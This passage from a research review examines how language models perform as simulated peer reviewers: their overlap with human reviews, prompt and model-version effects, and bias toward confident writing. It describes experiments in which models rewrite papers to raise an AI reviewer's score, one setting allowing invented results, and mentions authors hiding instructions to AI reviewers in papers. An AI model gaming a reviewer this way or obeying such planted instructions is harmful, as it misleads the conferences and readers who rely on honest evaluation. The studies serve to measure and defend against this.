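| GPT-4's comments, in one reviewer's list | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| One reviewer's comments, in another's list | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4's comments, in at least one reviewer's list | 57.55% | 77.18% |
| GPT-4's comments, in a review of a different paper | 0.43% | 3.91% |

GPT-4 therefore overlapped with a reviewer about as much as a second reviewer did. Two reviewers overlap little, so this is a modest standard, as it was for ratings.

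People checked both of the automated steps. Extraction was nearly perfect, with an F1 score of 96.8%. Matching was less reliable, at 82.4%. F1 combines *precision* (P), here the share of the program's matches that people accepted, with *recall* (R), the share of people's matches that the program found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Matching had a recall of 87.8% and a precision of 77.7%, meaning that people rejected more than a fifth of the pairs GPT-4 had matched. The same program produced both the GPT-4 figures and the human baseline, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either figure alone. But GPT-4 may match its own comments more easily than human ones.

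### The shuffled control

A model could get a good hit rate by telling every author to run more experiments. To test for this, Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's review of one paper with human reviews of another from the same journal and subject category, or from the same year of ICLR. If GPT-4's comments had been generic, the overlap would have stayed about the same, but it fell to the tiny figures in the last row of the table.

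The shuffling result rules out the possibility that GPT-4 wrote one standard review for every paper. It is weaker evidence that the criticisms were insightful. A model could recommend testing a drug on more animals in one review and a robot in more rooms in another. These are the same stock criticism, but a matching program would probably not pair them because the subjects differ. Shuffling therefore shows that comments are tied to the paper's content, which a model can achieve by adding the right nouns to a stock criticism.

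### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit rate is calculated over the model's points, so it doesn't show how much of a human review the model covered. GPT-4 was more likely to raise a criticism that several ICLR reviewers shared, but it still missed most of these. It raised 15.39% of the points that only one reviewer made, 26.21% of those that two made and 39.33% of those that three or more made.

The length of a list also affects measured agreement. If a reviewer makes five points, a model makes ten, and four of them match, the hit rate is 40%, but the model has covered 80% of the reviewer's points. A model can raise its coverage by listing more points, without getting better at judging which ones matter.

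*PRAIB* measured how many of the weaknesses in human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS 2025 papers were also raised by language models. GPT-5 covered 93% of them and DeepSeek-V3 covered 70%. But GPT-5 listed 10.2 weaknesses per review, compared with 5.6 for people and 4.3 for DeepSeek-V3. If each match pairs one model comment with one human comment, about half of GPT-5's points had a human counterpart, compared with about nine-tenths of DeepSeek-V3's.

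These coverage figures are far higher than GPT-4's in 2023. The models have improved, but the matching program may also have been more lenient. Even Gemma 3 12B, a small model, covered 77% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. A shuffled control on the same reviews would help separate the two explanations.

Overlap also depends on the papers. In the study by Liang and colleagues, 47.09% of GPT-4's comments on rejected ICLR papers matched a given reviewer's, compared with 30.63% for papers accepted as orals. (The study's abstract gives 43.80% for rejected papers, but the main text gives this as the figure for two human reviewers.) Weak papers probably have more obvious flaws, which makes it easier for any two readers to list the same ones. GPT-4 also read revised versions of the accepted papers, in which the authors had already fixed what reviewers complained about. This may have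 lowered its overlap on those papers, but the revisions can't be the main cause, because the overlap between two human reviewers, who had read the same version, differed even more, at 23.54% for orals and 43.80% for rejected papers.

Overlap doesn't show whether a criticism is correct or how serious it is, so a match on a missing citation counts as much as a match on a broken proof.

### Labelling comments by topic

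*Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares what reviewers pay attention to rather than their exact points, a method called *focus-level evaluation*. Each strength or weakness gets two labels. The *target* is the part of the paper the comment is about: the problem, prior research, method, theory, experiments, conclusions or the paper as a whole. The *aspect* is the quality being judged: impact, novelty, clarity, validity or nothing specific. For example, a complaint that a paper leaves out an obvious competing method would be labelled "experiment" and "validity".

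The study used 676 papers from ICLR 2021 to 2024 (685 in another passage). It included only rejected papers, because OpenReview shows accepted papers in their revised form. For the human side, GPT-4o extracted strengths and weaknesses from the *meta-review*, in which the area chair sums up the reviews and explains the decision, and added details from the individual reviews. Eight models then reviewed the same papers, and another model, o3-mini, labelled all the comments by target and aspect. On 327 comments that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, its agreement with them was 0.85 for targets and 0.86 for aspects.

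The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 score of 0.37 for matching the combinations of target and aspect in the human meta-reviews. Its recall was 0.46 and its precision was 0.31, partly because models made more points on average (7.9) than the meta-reviews contained (5.4). The score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. A meta-review draws on several reviews and a discussion, so a single human reviewer would also miss some of its points and add others.

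Scores for individual labels varied widely, but a high one can be misleading. For validity among the weaknesses, DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and Llama-405B all scored exactly 0.95. A program that criticised the validity of every paper would have perfect recall, and its precision would be the share p of papers whose meta-review does so too. Its F1 score would be:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A model that criticises validity in every review would score 0.95 if about 90% of the meta-reviews criticise it too, which is plausible for rejected papers. The three models probably got the same score because each criticised validity almost every time. The score doesn't show that they could identify which papers had a validity problem.

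The same three models scored 0.66 for novelty among the strengths, but only 0.12, 0.12 and 0.01 among the weaknesses. They often praised papers for being new but hardly ever criticised them for lacking novelty.

The breadth of the labels also affects agreement. In *Identifying Aspects in Peer Reviews*, Lu, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2025) had GPT-4o name the aspects in 1,094 reviews without giving it a list. It produced 14,574 different names, from which they built 16 broad categories. One of these, methodology, came up for nearly every paper, so two reviewers would almost always "agree" on it. Human annotators accepted 91% of the model's labels, which is easier than choosing the same labels independently, but they had only fair agreement with one another.

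*Beyond Imitation* applies Shin and colleagues' labels to newer models. It compares the overall mix of topics using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

Here P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of comments with label k in the two sets of reviews. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and increases as they differ more. For the aspects of weaknesses, it was 0.09 for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It was 0.49 for GPT-5.1, slightly worse than the 0.44 for the much older GPT-4o mini.

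A low divergence means that a model raises topics such as novelty about as often as people do, but not that it raises them about the right papers. Matching each of the model's reviews with the wrong paper wouldn't change the mix of topics or the divergence, so the shuffled control that GPT-4 passed in 2023 can't be used here.

### Choosing from reason codes

Topic labels can group different criticisms. Shin and colleagues point out that "experiment" and "validity" could describe either a missing competing method or a missing ablation study. Reason codes, such as those in Tan and colleagues' ten-aspect scheme, can separate the two if the list has a code for each.

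The simplest measure of agreement is the share of papers for which the model and the human reviewer have the same code. Only papers where the reviewer discussed the aspect should count, since there is otherwise no human reason to compare. Some agreement will be due to chance. With eight equally common codes, two random choices would match 12.5% of the time. If one code accounts for 60% of choices and the other seven share the rest equally, two random choices would match 38% of the time. In that second case, an observed agreement of 50% would give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.19.

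Codes can also create disagreements. A reviewer and a model may notice the same two problems with an experiment but get different codes, because the scheme allows only one per aspect. Allowing several codes, or ranking the top two, would reduce this problem. Codes with similar meanings can create disagreements too, so a study should also report agreement after merging them.

### Where models and people direct their criticism

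The most consistent difference is that human reviewers criticise a paper's writing more than models do. Li and colleagues sorted the weaknesses from their twelve-model comparison into six topics. Clarity made up a smaller share of the criticism from nearly all the models than from people, by 14 to 20 percentage points for seven of them. Several models gave a larger share to reproducibility than people did, five of them by 8 to 13 points. Most models matched the human mix of topics more closely for strengths than for weaknesses.

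A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer complaints. Most of the models wrote two to three times as much as people did, so a model that made two complaints about clarity out of ten could match a person who made two out of five. The prompt also told the models to assess all six topics, which may have spread their comments more evenly. Many of the papers had been accepted, so the models may have read versions in which the authors had already improved the writing. Such revisions don't fully explain the difference, because Shin and colleagues used only rejected papers and still found that people divided their attention more evenly between validity, novelty and clarity than the models did.

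Novelty is the other long-standing gap between models and human reviewers. In 2023, GPT-4 was 10.69 times less likely than people to comment on novelty, and 7.27 times more likely to comment on the implications of the research. The gap may now depend on the model. *Beyond Imitation* found that GPT-5.1 still gave novelty too little weight when criticising papers, but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro covered a mix of aspects much closer to that of human reviewers.

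Models and people may both criticise a paper's experiments but ask for different ones. Liang and colleagues found that people were 6.71 times more likely than GPT-4 to ask for ablation studies, while GPT-4 was 2.19 times more likely to ask for tests on more datasets. A reviewer can ask for another dataset while knowing little about the method, but needs to know which component might be unnecessary to ask for a useful ablation.

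Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared human and model criticisms of their 300 ICLR 2026 papers without choosing the topics in advance. A program converted each weakness into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then sorted the weaknesses into 14 groups. Reviews from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 criticized missing comparisons with competing methods more often than human reviews did, and computing costs less often. Even with these different reasons, the ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from the human ones on rejected papers and posters.

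The 14 groups are somewhat arbitrary. No number of groups was clearly best, and some groups mix a type of criticism with a research area, such as limited novelty in work on diffusion models. But people and models reviewed the same papers, so differences in subject matter can't explain the result.

Counting words is less reliable than labelling whole comments, because a reviewer might use a word in praise, in criticism or in passing. In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that "theoretical" was the top keyword in reviews by all three models they tested, while "methods" was the top keyword in human reviews. They concluded that models give priority to theory. Shin and colleagues, who labelled whole comments, found that models focus mainly on methods and experiments.

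The newest models also base more of their criticisms on the appendix than human reviewers do. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Claude models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) to review 200 ICLR 2027 papers with long appendices. On average, 62% of the weaknesses in these reviews drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024 and below 30% for GPT-5, an earlier model.

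The people and the models reviewed different papers, and those the models reviewed had longer appendices (at least 15 pages, compared with 10), but this is unlikely to explain the sevenfold difference. People more often criticised the first five pages, where authors explain their aims and why they matter. The models almost never did, and they were as likely to criticise a detail on page 25 as the main results.

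Human reviewers and models also made different kinds of complaints about appendices. Presentation accounted for 32.2% of the human complaints but only 2.1% of the models', and people often objected that authors had moved essential material out of the main text. The models' complaints included small mismatches between the appendix and the main text and requests for more statistical tests. Current models seem to read more thoroughly than people do but to be worse at judging which parts of a paper matter most.

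### Whether the stated reasons explain the score

Agreement with human reviewers on a paper's weaknesses doesn't guarantee agreement on the verdict, and two models can notice similar kinds of problems yet draw very different conclusions from them. In a study by Shin and colleagues, o1 matched the human labels for weaknesses slightly better than GPT-4o did, with an F1 score of 0.39 compared with 0.35. ICLR had rejected every paper in the sample, but o1 recommended rejecting only 3% of them and GPT-4o 28%. The difference in F1 is small, so this doesn't prove that reasons and verdicts are unrelated.

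One explanation is that a list of weaknesses shows little about how serious they are. Two reviewers may both write that the experiments are limited, when one means that the paper's claim has no support and the other would like to see another dataset. Severity matters more than the number of complaints. In the human reviews that *PRAIB* analysed, rejected papers had only slightly more weaknesses on average than accepted ones (5.9 compared with 5.2).

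The number of complaints is even less informative in reviews written by models, because models list about as many points whatever the paper is like. In Shin and colleagues' data, o1-mini listed an average of 5.0 strengths and 5.5 weaknesses, although the meta-reviews of the same papers contained about twice as many weaknesses as strengths. A similar number of each does not necessarily mean that the model weighed the strengths against the weaknesses.

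A model may state its reasons after the score, for example when the answer template puts the overall rating first. Even when the critique comes first, the rating may depend on impressions that the critique leaves out. This would fit Guo's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 rated papers much more harshly when it worked only from its own critiques.

Researchers could test a model's stated reason for a score by fixing the flaw in the paper and generating a new review. If the first review gave a missing comparison as the reason for a low score, adding a convincing comparison should raise the score. If the score stays the same and the new review criticises something else, the missing comparison was probably not the reason.

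### Points that no human reviewer made

One objection to all of these comparisons is that a model may overlap little with human reviews because it found real problems that people missed. This is reasonable, since human reviewers also miss each other's points. In the 2023 study, about 65% of one ICLR reviewer's comments had no match in another's list. Current models also examine appendices that most reviewers barely criticise, so their overlap with people could fall as the models read more carefully.

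In a survey by Liang and colleagues, 308 researchers received GPT-4 reviews of their own papers, and 65.3% thought the feedback offered at least some perspectives that people had overlooked or underemphasised. The participants were volunteers, so their views may not be representative, and the perspectives they considered new could still be wrong.

The objection shows that a review with low overlap isn't necessarily bad, but its extra points could still be wrong, because a model that invents problems will also have low overlap. The only way to tell valid points from invented ones is to check them against the paper. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues did this when they compared the reviews, and Ghosh and colleagues leave it to future work, although they describe many of the criticisms of appendices as valid.

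Points that match a human review also need checking, because a model that repeats a reviewer's mistakes still gets credit for overlap. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students in AI check human reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed were incorrect or rested on a false premise, and that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

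The students spent 244 hours checking 657 points, or about 22 minutes per point. At that rate, checking the ten or so weaknesses in a typical GPT-5 review would take nearly four hours. Models can't yet do this reliably. Eight leading models of the time had kappas of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the students' judgements, mostly because the models reasoned poorly. They did better when they checked each premise of a criticism separately.

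*Beyond Imitation* avoids the need for human reviews by planting known errors. Its benchmark contains 1,164 contradictions that a program inserted into 257 published papers. A system based on Claude Sonnet 4 found more than 70% of those that contradicted a main claim, where an error counted as found if any of four reviews mentioned it. The system did worse on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a real mistake, identifying the exact mistake in 16% of cases and a similar problem in 26%. However, many of those papers were in mathematics and physics, and the system was designed for machine learning papers.

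Planting errors in papers shows which ones a model misses, but not how many of its other criticisms are false. A system that criticized every paragraph would find most of the planted errors. A proper test would have experts judge unmatched points from both models and people, without knowing who wrote each one. They would judge both whether a point is correct and whether it should affect the decision, since a model could be right about dozens of small mismatches in an appendix and still miss the reason to reject the paper.

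## What changes a simulated score when the research stays the same

Every agreement figure so far comes from a particular model, prompt and set of papers. Researchers have also changed the prompt, the model version or the papers' wording without changing the research, and each of these changes can move scores, sometimes enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The shift is fairly easy to correct when all the scores move together, but harder when some papers gain relative to others.

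### The prompt

Qin and colleagues tested ten prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2, five of which form a series. The first had only the paper, the review form and a basic scoring guide. The second added reviewer guidelines, and the third added rules on conduct and ethics. The fourth gave the model the role of an area chair and had instructions to review conservatively, to require clear novelty, sound methods and strong evaluation for a 6 or higher, and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when undecided. The fifth was the prompt with past score patterns and an instruction to lower the first rating. The other five prompts specified a style of review, such as critical or quick.

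| Prompt | Mean signed difference | MAE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.460 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| With reviewer guidelines | 1.397 | 1.526 | 0.392 |
| With conduct and ethics rules | 1.399 | 1.528 | 0.399 |
| Area chair | 0.199 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| Past scores and lowering | 0.052 | 0.961 | 0.321 |
| Standard | 1.330 | 1.464 | 0.423 |
| Constructive | 1.295 | 1.449 | 0.389 |
| Critical | 0.748 | 1.115 | 0.403 |
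| Domain expert | 1.362 | 1.495 | 0.415 |
| Quick | 1.359 | 1.490 | 0.407 |

Compared with the basic prompt, the area chair prompt cut the mean difference from 1.460 to 0.199 points and the MAE from 1.577 to 0.942. The rank correlation only rose from 0.377 to 0.387. Splitting the error into two parts shows why:

average squared difference = (mean signed difference)² + variance of the signed differences

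The first part, which measures how far the ratings are too high or too low overall, fell from 2.13 with the basic prompt to 0.04 with the area chair prompt. The second part, which measures how much the model's error varies from paper to paper, barely changed, from 1.34 to 1.33. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, subtracting 1.26 points from every rating under the basic prompt would also have produced an MAE of about 0.94, without changing the order of any two papers.

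The instructions themselves make this unsurprising. A rule to choose the lower score when in doubt applies to every paper and contains no information about which papers are better. Stricter criteria could in principle have changed which papers the model preferred, but they had little effect of that kind. (The area chair prompt changed several instructions at once, so the study can't show which one lowered the ratings.)

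Even the improved MAE is not impressive. Other figures in the study imply that the human averages had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so giving every paper the same rating could have achieved an MAE of about 1.0. Qin and colleagues also trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict human ratings from the papers. On papers left out of its training, it had an MAE of 0.790 and a rank correlation of 0.607, much better than DeepSeek's results with any of the ten prompts. The papers therefore contain more information about their human ratings than DeepSeek's scores reflected, although some of it may be superficial, such as length.

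Choosing the prompt with the lowest mean absolute error (MAE) can make the ranking worse. The critical prompt included an instruction not to lower scores mechanically, but DeepSeek's overall ratings were still 0.58 points lower on average than with the standard prompt. For soundness, the critical prompt had the lowest MAE of the ten prompts (0.35) but also the lowest rank correlation (0.23, compared with 0.35 for the standard prompt).

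A prompt that works for one model may not suit another. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested five prompts with six models on 984 papers from 2024 and 2025. The papers came from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing and rates them from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The prompts ranged from a bare request for a review to one that included the venue's guidelines and told the model to act as a senior expert. No prompt was consistently the best. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini had a mean absolute error of 0.58 with one prompt but averaged 0.88 across all five. Giving every paper a 2.5 would have produced an error of 0.75.

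Scores also vary when the same model is run again with the same prompt. Hatzel and colleagues ran four of the models three times with each prompt. The overall MAE was nearly identical each time, but the three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, and they were more than half a point apart for 22.1%. A repeated study can therefore get the same average error even though many individual papers' scores change.

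### The model version

Guo measured the effect of a new model version by giving two versions the same papers and the same prompt, then comparing their accept shares, the fraction of ratings that favored acceptance (a 3 or a 4 at ICLR 2027). On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the accept share fell from 62% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 10% for Claude Opus 5.5, a drop of 52 points (95% interval 45 to 58). On 60 submissions, it fell from 68% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a drop of 53 points (40 to 65). No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison.

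Chance is an unlikely explanation. Before running these reviews, Guo had defined drift as a drop of 25 points. Repeating the reviews with the same version moved at most five of 24 papers across the line between accept and reject. About 24% of all initial human ratings at ICLR 2027 were on the accept side, so the older versions were too lenient and the newer ones too harsh.

Of eleven steps from one model generation to the next, six lowered the share of papers accepted by 25 to 71 percentage points and five changed it by 12 points or less. A conference could not have predicted the size of one change from the one before. On the 24 main papers, successive Opus versions accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%, while no OpenAI model accepted more than 29%.

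Telling the models how many papers to accept didn't bring their accept shares closer to the target. Guo added to the prompt that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and that only the top 30% or so should get a 3 or a 4. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the papers, more than before, and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%. The software around the model can also change the scores. Replacing the standing instructions in Anthropic's Claude Code program with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's accept share to 57% but left every Opus 5.5 rating unchanged.

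### Whether the critique or the scoring changed

A new version could find more faults in a paper, or it could judge the same faults more severely. Guo separated these possibilities by *cross-scoring*:

1. Both versions review the same paper.
2. Guo strips the scores and verdicts from both reviews, as in the earlier test of Opus 4.6's own critiques.
3. Each version, in a new session and without the paper, rates both critiques.

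In their own full reviews of 79 papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 65% and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%. When they rated the stripped critiques, the accept shares were:

| Rated by | Critiques by Opus 4.6 | Critiques by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 28% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 49% | 7% |

The drop of 51 points then splits into three terms. The *critique term* is the effect of replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's, which lowers the accept share by 28 points when Opus 4.6 rates them and by 42 when Opus 5.5 does, or 35 on average. The *scorer term* is the effect of having Opus 5.5 instead of Opus 4.6 rate the same critiques, which raises the share by 14 points on average. The *verdict term* is the change in generosity that the critiques don't explain. Opus 4.6's accept share was 37 points higher in its full reviews than when it rated its own critiques, and Opus 5.5's was only 7 points higher, so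 this term is −30 points.

| Versions compared | Papers | Total change | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 | 79 | −51 | −35 | +14 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 24 | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, scorer also sees the paper | 22 | −68 | −36 | −14 | −18 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, scorer also sees the paper | 24 | −25 | −21 | −12 | +9 |

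(All changes are in percentage points, and rounding means that some rows don't add up exactly.)

In the Claude and Gemini lines, the largest part of the drop came from the new version's critiques of the papers. The part due to the scorer is less stable. Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Opus 4.6 when it saw only the critique, and harsher when it also saw the paper. The split between critique and scorer therefore depends partly on how the scoring is set up.

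Opus 5.5's critiques were harsher in substance as well as tone. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had written none of the critiques, also accepted fewer papers when it worked from Opus 5.5's critiques than from Opus 4.6's, a gap of 35 percentage points. Guo then had another model rewrite every critique in neutral language, keeping each technical point but dropping words such as "serious" and "minor". The gap shrank to 24 percentage points, so about a third of it came from the wording and the rest from the technical content.

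Opus 5.5's rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. If that check is reliable, Opus 5.5 found about twice as many real problems in the same papers. Its ratings aren't necessarily more correct, because most of the extra problems could be minor.

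The topics that reviews criticised also changed with the model version. Only 18% of Opus 4.6's reviews criticised a paper's novelty, compared with 46% to 83% for the Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards. The earlier finding that language models focus too little on novelty may therefore depend on the model version.

### Writing style

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether a paper's wording affects its score. They used the same 504 ICLR 2026 papers as in their comparison with human reviewers, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 research areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways. One version imitated the English of a native speaker and another that of a non-native speaker, both without adding grammatical mistakes. A third was more confident than the original, and a fourth was more cautious. The researchers told the model not to change claims, results, numbers, citations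 or technical terms.

A cautious version might use "the method appears to improve accuracy" where a confident one would use "the method clearly improves accuracy." Linguists call expressions of doubt *hedges* and expressions of certainty *boosters*. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8, and the originals had 1.5.

Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. For the confident and cautious versions, a rating above 4.5 counted as an acceptance:

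| Model | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher | Average ratings (confident, cautious) | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
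| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models significantly favoured the confident versions. The average effect was less than a point, but it changed many decisions by models whose ratings lay near the cutoff. Of the three models in the human comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best closeness score and the best Brier score for predicting ICLR's decisions, but also the largest imbalance in decisions. Good agreement with human reviewers therefore doesn't rule out a strong bias. Differences between native and non-native English had no significant effect on any model's overall ratings.

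All six models rated the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the originals above both versions. The main effect is therefore probably a penalty for heavy hedging rather than a reward for confidence, although the rewriting instructions also removed all references to appendices, which may have lowered the ratings of both versions. Follow-up tests with three models support the hedging explanation. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings from all three, while removing boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

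Hedging can change what a paper claims. A reader may reasonably take "may improve" as a weaker claim than "improves", and the cautious versions scored lowest on an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals. But the data and experiments were the same, and all six models still gave the confident versions higher scores for evidence and soundness, as well as for the overall rating. The study didn't test human reviewers on the rewrites, and they might show the same bias. The cautious versions also had nine times as many hedges as the originals, so ordinary differences between authors probably affect scores less.

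Admitting specific limitations doesn't seem to lower a paper's simulated score much. Guo deleted such admissions from 21 public papers and, for comparison, deleted background text of similar length from the same papers. Removing the limitations lowered the percentiles from two GPT models by 1.1 points on average and those from Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.4, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

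Title length is also associated with simulated scores, for reasons nobody has explained. Relative to human ratings, the four models that Qin and colleagues compared scored the third of papers with the longest titles 0.74 to 0.91 points above the third with the shortest, after adjustment for research area and many other features. That gap is larger than most of the differences between the confident and cautious versions. Because the study was observational, papers with long titles may differ in ways that the adjustment missed. An experiment that changed only the title would show whether title length itself affects the score.

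### Rewriting aimed at the AI reviewer

Authors who expect an AI reviewer can run one themselves and revise the paper until its score improves. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* calls the automated form of this *paper laundering*. In its experiment, a model received a paper's source file and an AI review of it, then rewrote the whole paper in a single pass to get a higher score. The AI reviewer then rated the new version. The test used 60 ICLR 2026 papers and 24 combinations of four rewriting prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper.

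It is less clear that the rewriting left the research the same. The prompts asked the model to address every weakness, add missing comparisons and deepen the analysis. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that the papers don't deserve higher scores even if they are clearer, because the process adds no experiments, has no human oversight and is designed to please the AI reviewer. Clearer writing may explain part of the gain, but unsupported interpretations should have lowered the scores.

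The rewritten papers also contained more hedges, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues found to lower scores. Both results can hold if the rewriting added far fewer hedges than the cautious versions had, or if other changes outweighed the hedges' effect.

Hatzel and colleagues put stricter limits on the rewriting. Ten times for each of their 984 papers, the model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed the paper and proposed an edit in response, and a second check rejected types of edits that the rules didn't allow. In the *constrained* setting, the prompt allowed only superficial changes. The *default* setting used a prompt based on the one for paper laundering, without the instructions that could lead to deeper changes. The *adversarial* setting allowed any change, including made-up results. As a control, the model also reviewed each unedited paper ten times.

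| Setting | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |
| Constrained | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |

(The effect size is Cohen's d, which expresses the average change in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small.)

After superficial edits, 36% of papers scored higher, compared with 27% without edits. The edits therefore added only about nine percentage points to the share of scores that rose, and took about six off the share that fell. The effect was clearer for rejected papers, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

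Allowing the model to invent results helped less than cosmetic editing did. The model rarely invented any and mostly added material about methods instead, which may have introduced inconsistencies that the next review identified. The default prompt did not have a significant effect by the study's strict standard (p below 0.001). Some of the 0.45-point gain from paper laundering may therefore have come from the deeper changes that its prompts encouraged, though the GPT models may also be better at rewriting than Qwen3.6-35B.

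In both experiments, the author at least sometimes used the same model as the reviewer, which is the easiest case for the author. In the laundering experiment, when GPT models rewrote the papers, GPT reviewers tended to raise their ratings more than Claude did. Hatzel and colleagues didn't test whether their edits would also raise scores from a different model or a human reviewer.

Some researchers have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid.

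### What recalibration can repair

An agreement figure therefore holds only for the model version, the prompt and the kind of paper that produced it. Nearly all the tests used papers written for human reviewers. If a conference announced that it would use an AI reviewer, authors would start writing for that reviewer, and the earlier tests would no longer cover the papers it received.

Supporters of AI reviewing can reply that much of this can be fixed. A conference could use a single version throughout a review cycle, report which one it used, and correct its scores against human ones. This would work well for changes that affect all papers alike, such as the lower ratings from the area chair prompt. Guo tried a similar fix on pairs of versions by accepting the 30% of papers that each version rated highest. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their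 ordinary ratings, and the two Gemini versions agreed on 50 of 60, up from 27.

The new cutoffs made the versions agree with each other but did not noticeably improve their agreement with human reviewers. Guo measured that agreement by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reviewer-favoured papers that the model accepted and the share of other papers that it rejected. The new cutoffs changed balanced accuracy by between −0.07 and +0.03, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

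Recalibration also can't restore the order of papers when a new model version has changed it. Percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers, so the order stayed mostly the same, but two runs of the same version agreed more closely, at 0.87 to 0.94 on the main papers. The correlation between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna was only 0.10, though it was based on at most 24 papers. Applying one correction to all papers also leaves ratings too low in some research areas, such as learning theory.

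Recalibration doesn't help a cautious author whose paper scores half a point lower than a confidently written one, because it moves both scores together. It would cancel the gains from rewriting only if every author rewrote and gained equally. But gains vary from paper to paper, and authors who don't rewrite would fall behind.

Using a fixed model version may even make rewriting more effective at raising a paper's score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* calls on conferences to publish the prompts and model versions they use, so that outsiders can check for bias. Authors could then test their rewrites on the same model and prompt that will score their paper. Switching versions without notice would make that harder, but the conference would need new human ratings to recalibrate after every switch.

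## Leakage between human features, machine features and the score being predicted

Recalibration uses past human ratings to correct a language model's scores. Tan and colleagues use them to train a *predictor*, a statistical model that estimates a paper's average human rating (Y) from the language model's aspect scores and reason codes (A), from the matching information extracted from human reviews (H), or from both. On papers it was not trained on, the predictor's mean absolute error (MAE) was about 0.70 points with A from GPT-5-mini and below 0.50 with H.

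Human judgements (H) appear far more informative than the model's (A) in large part because of leakage, since H came from the same reviews whose ratings make up the score being predicted (Y). When Tan and colleagues used one review to predict the ratings of the paper's other reviewers, H usually did worse than A.

### What counts as leakage

Leakage occurs when a predictor has information in a test that it would not have in real use, so it looks more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* included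 648 papers in 30 fields.

Correcting leakage can overturn a study's main finding. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

They divide leakage into eight types, all of which could affect a study of review ratings:

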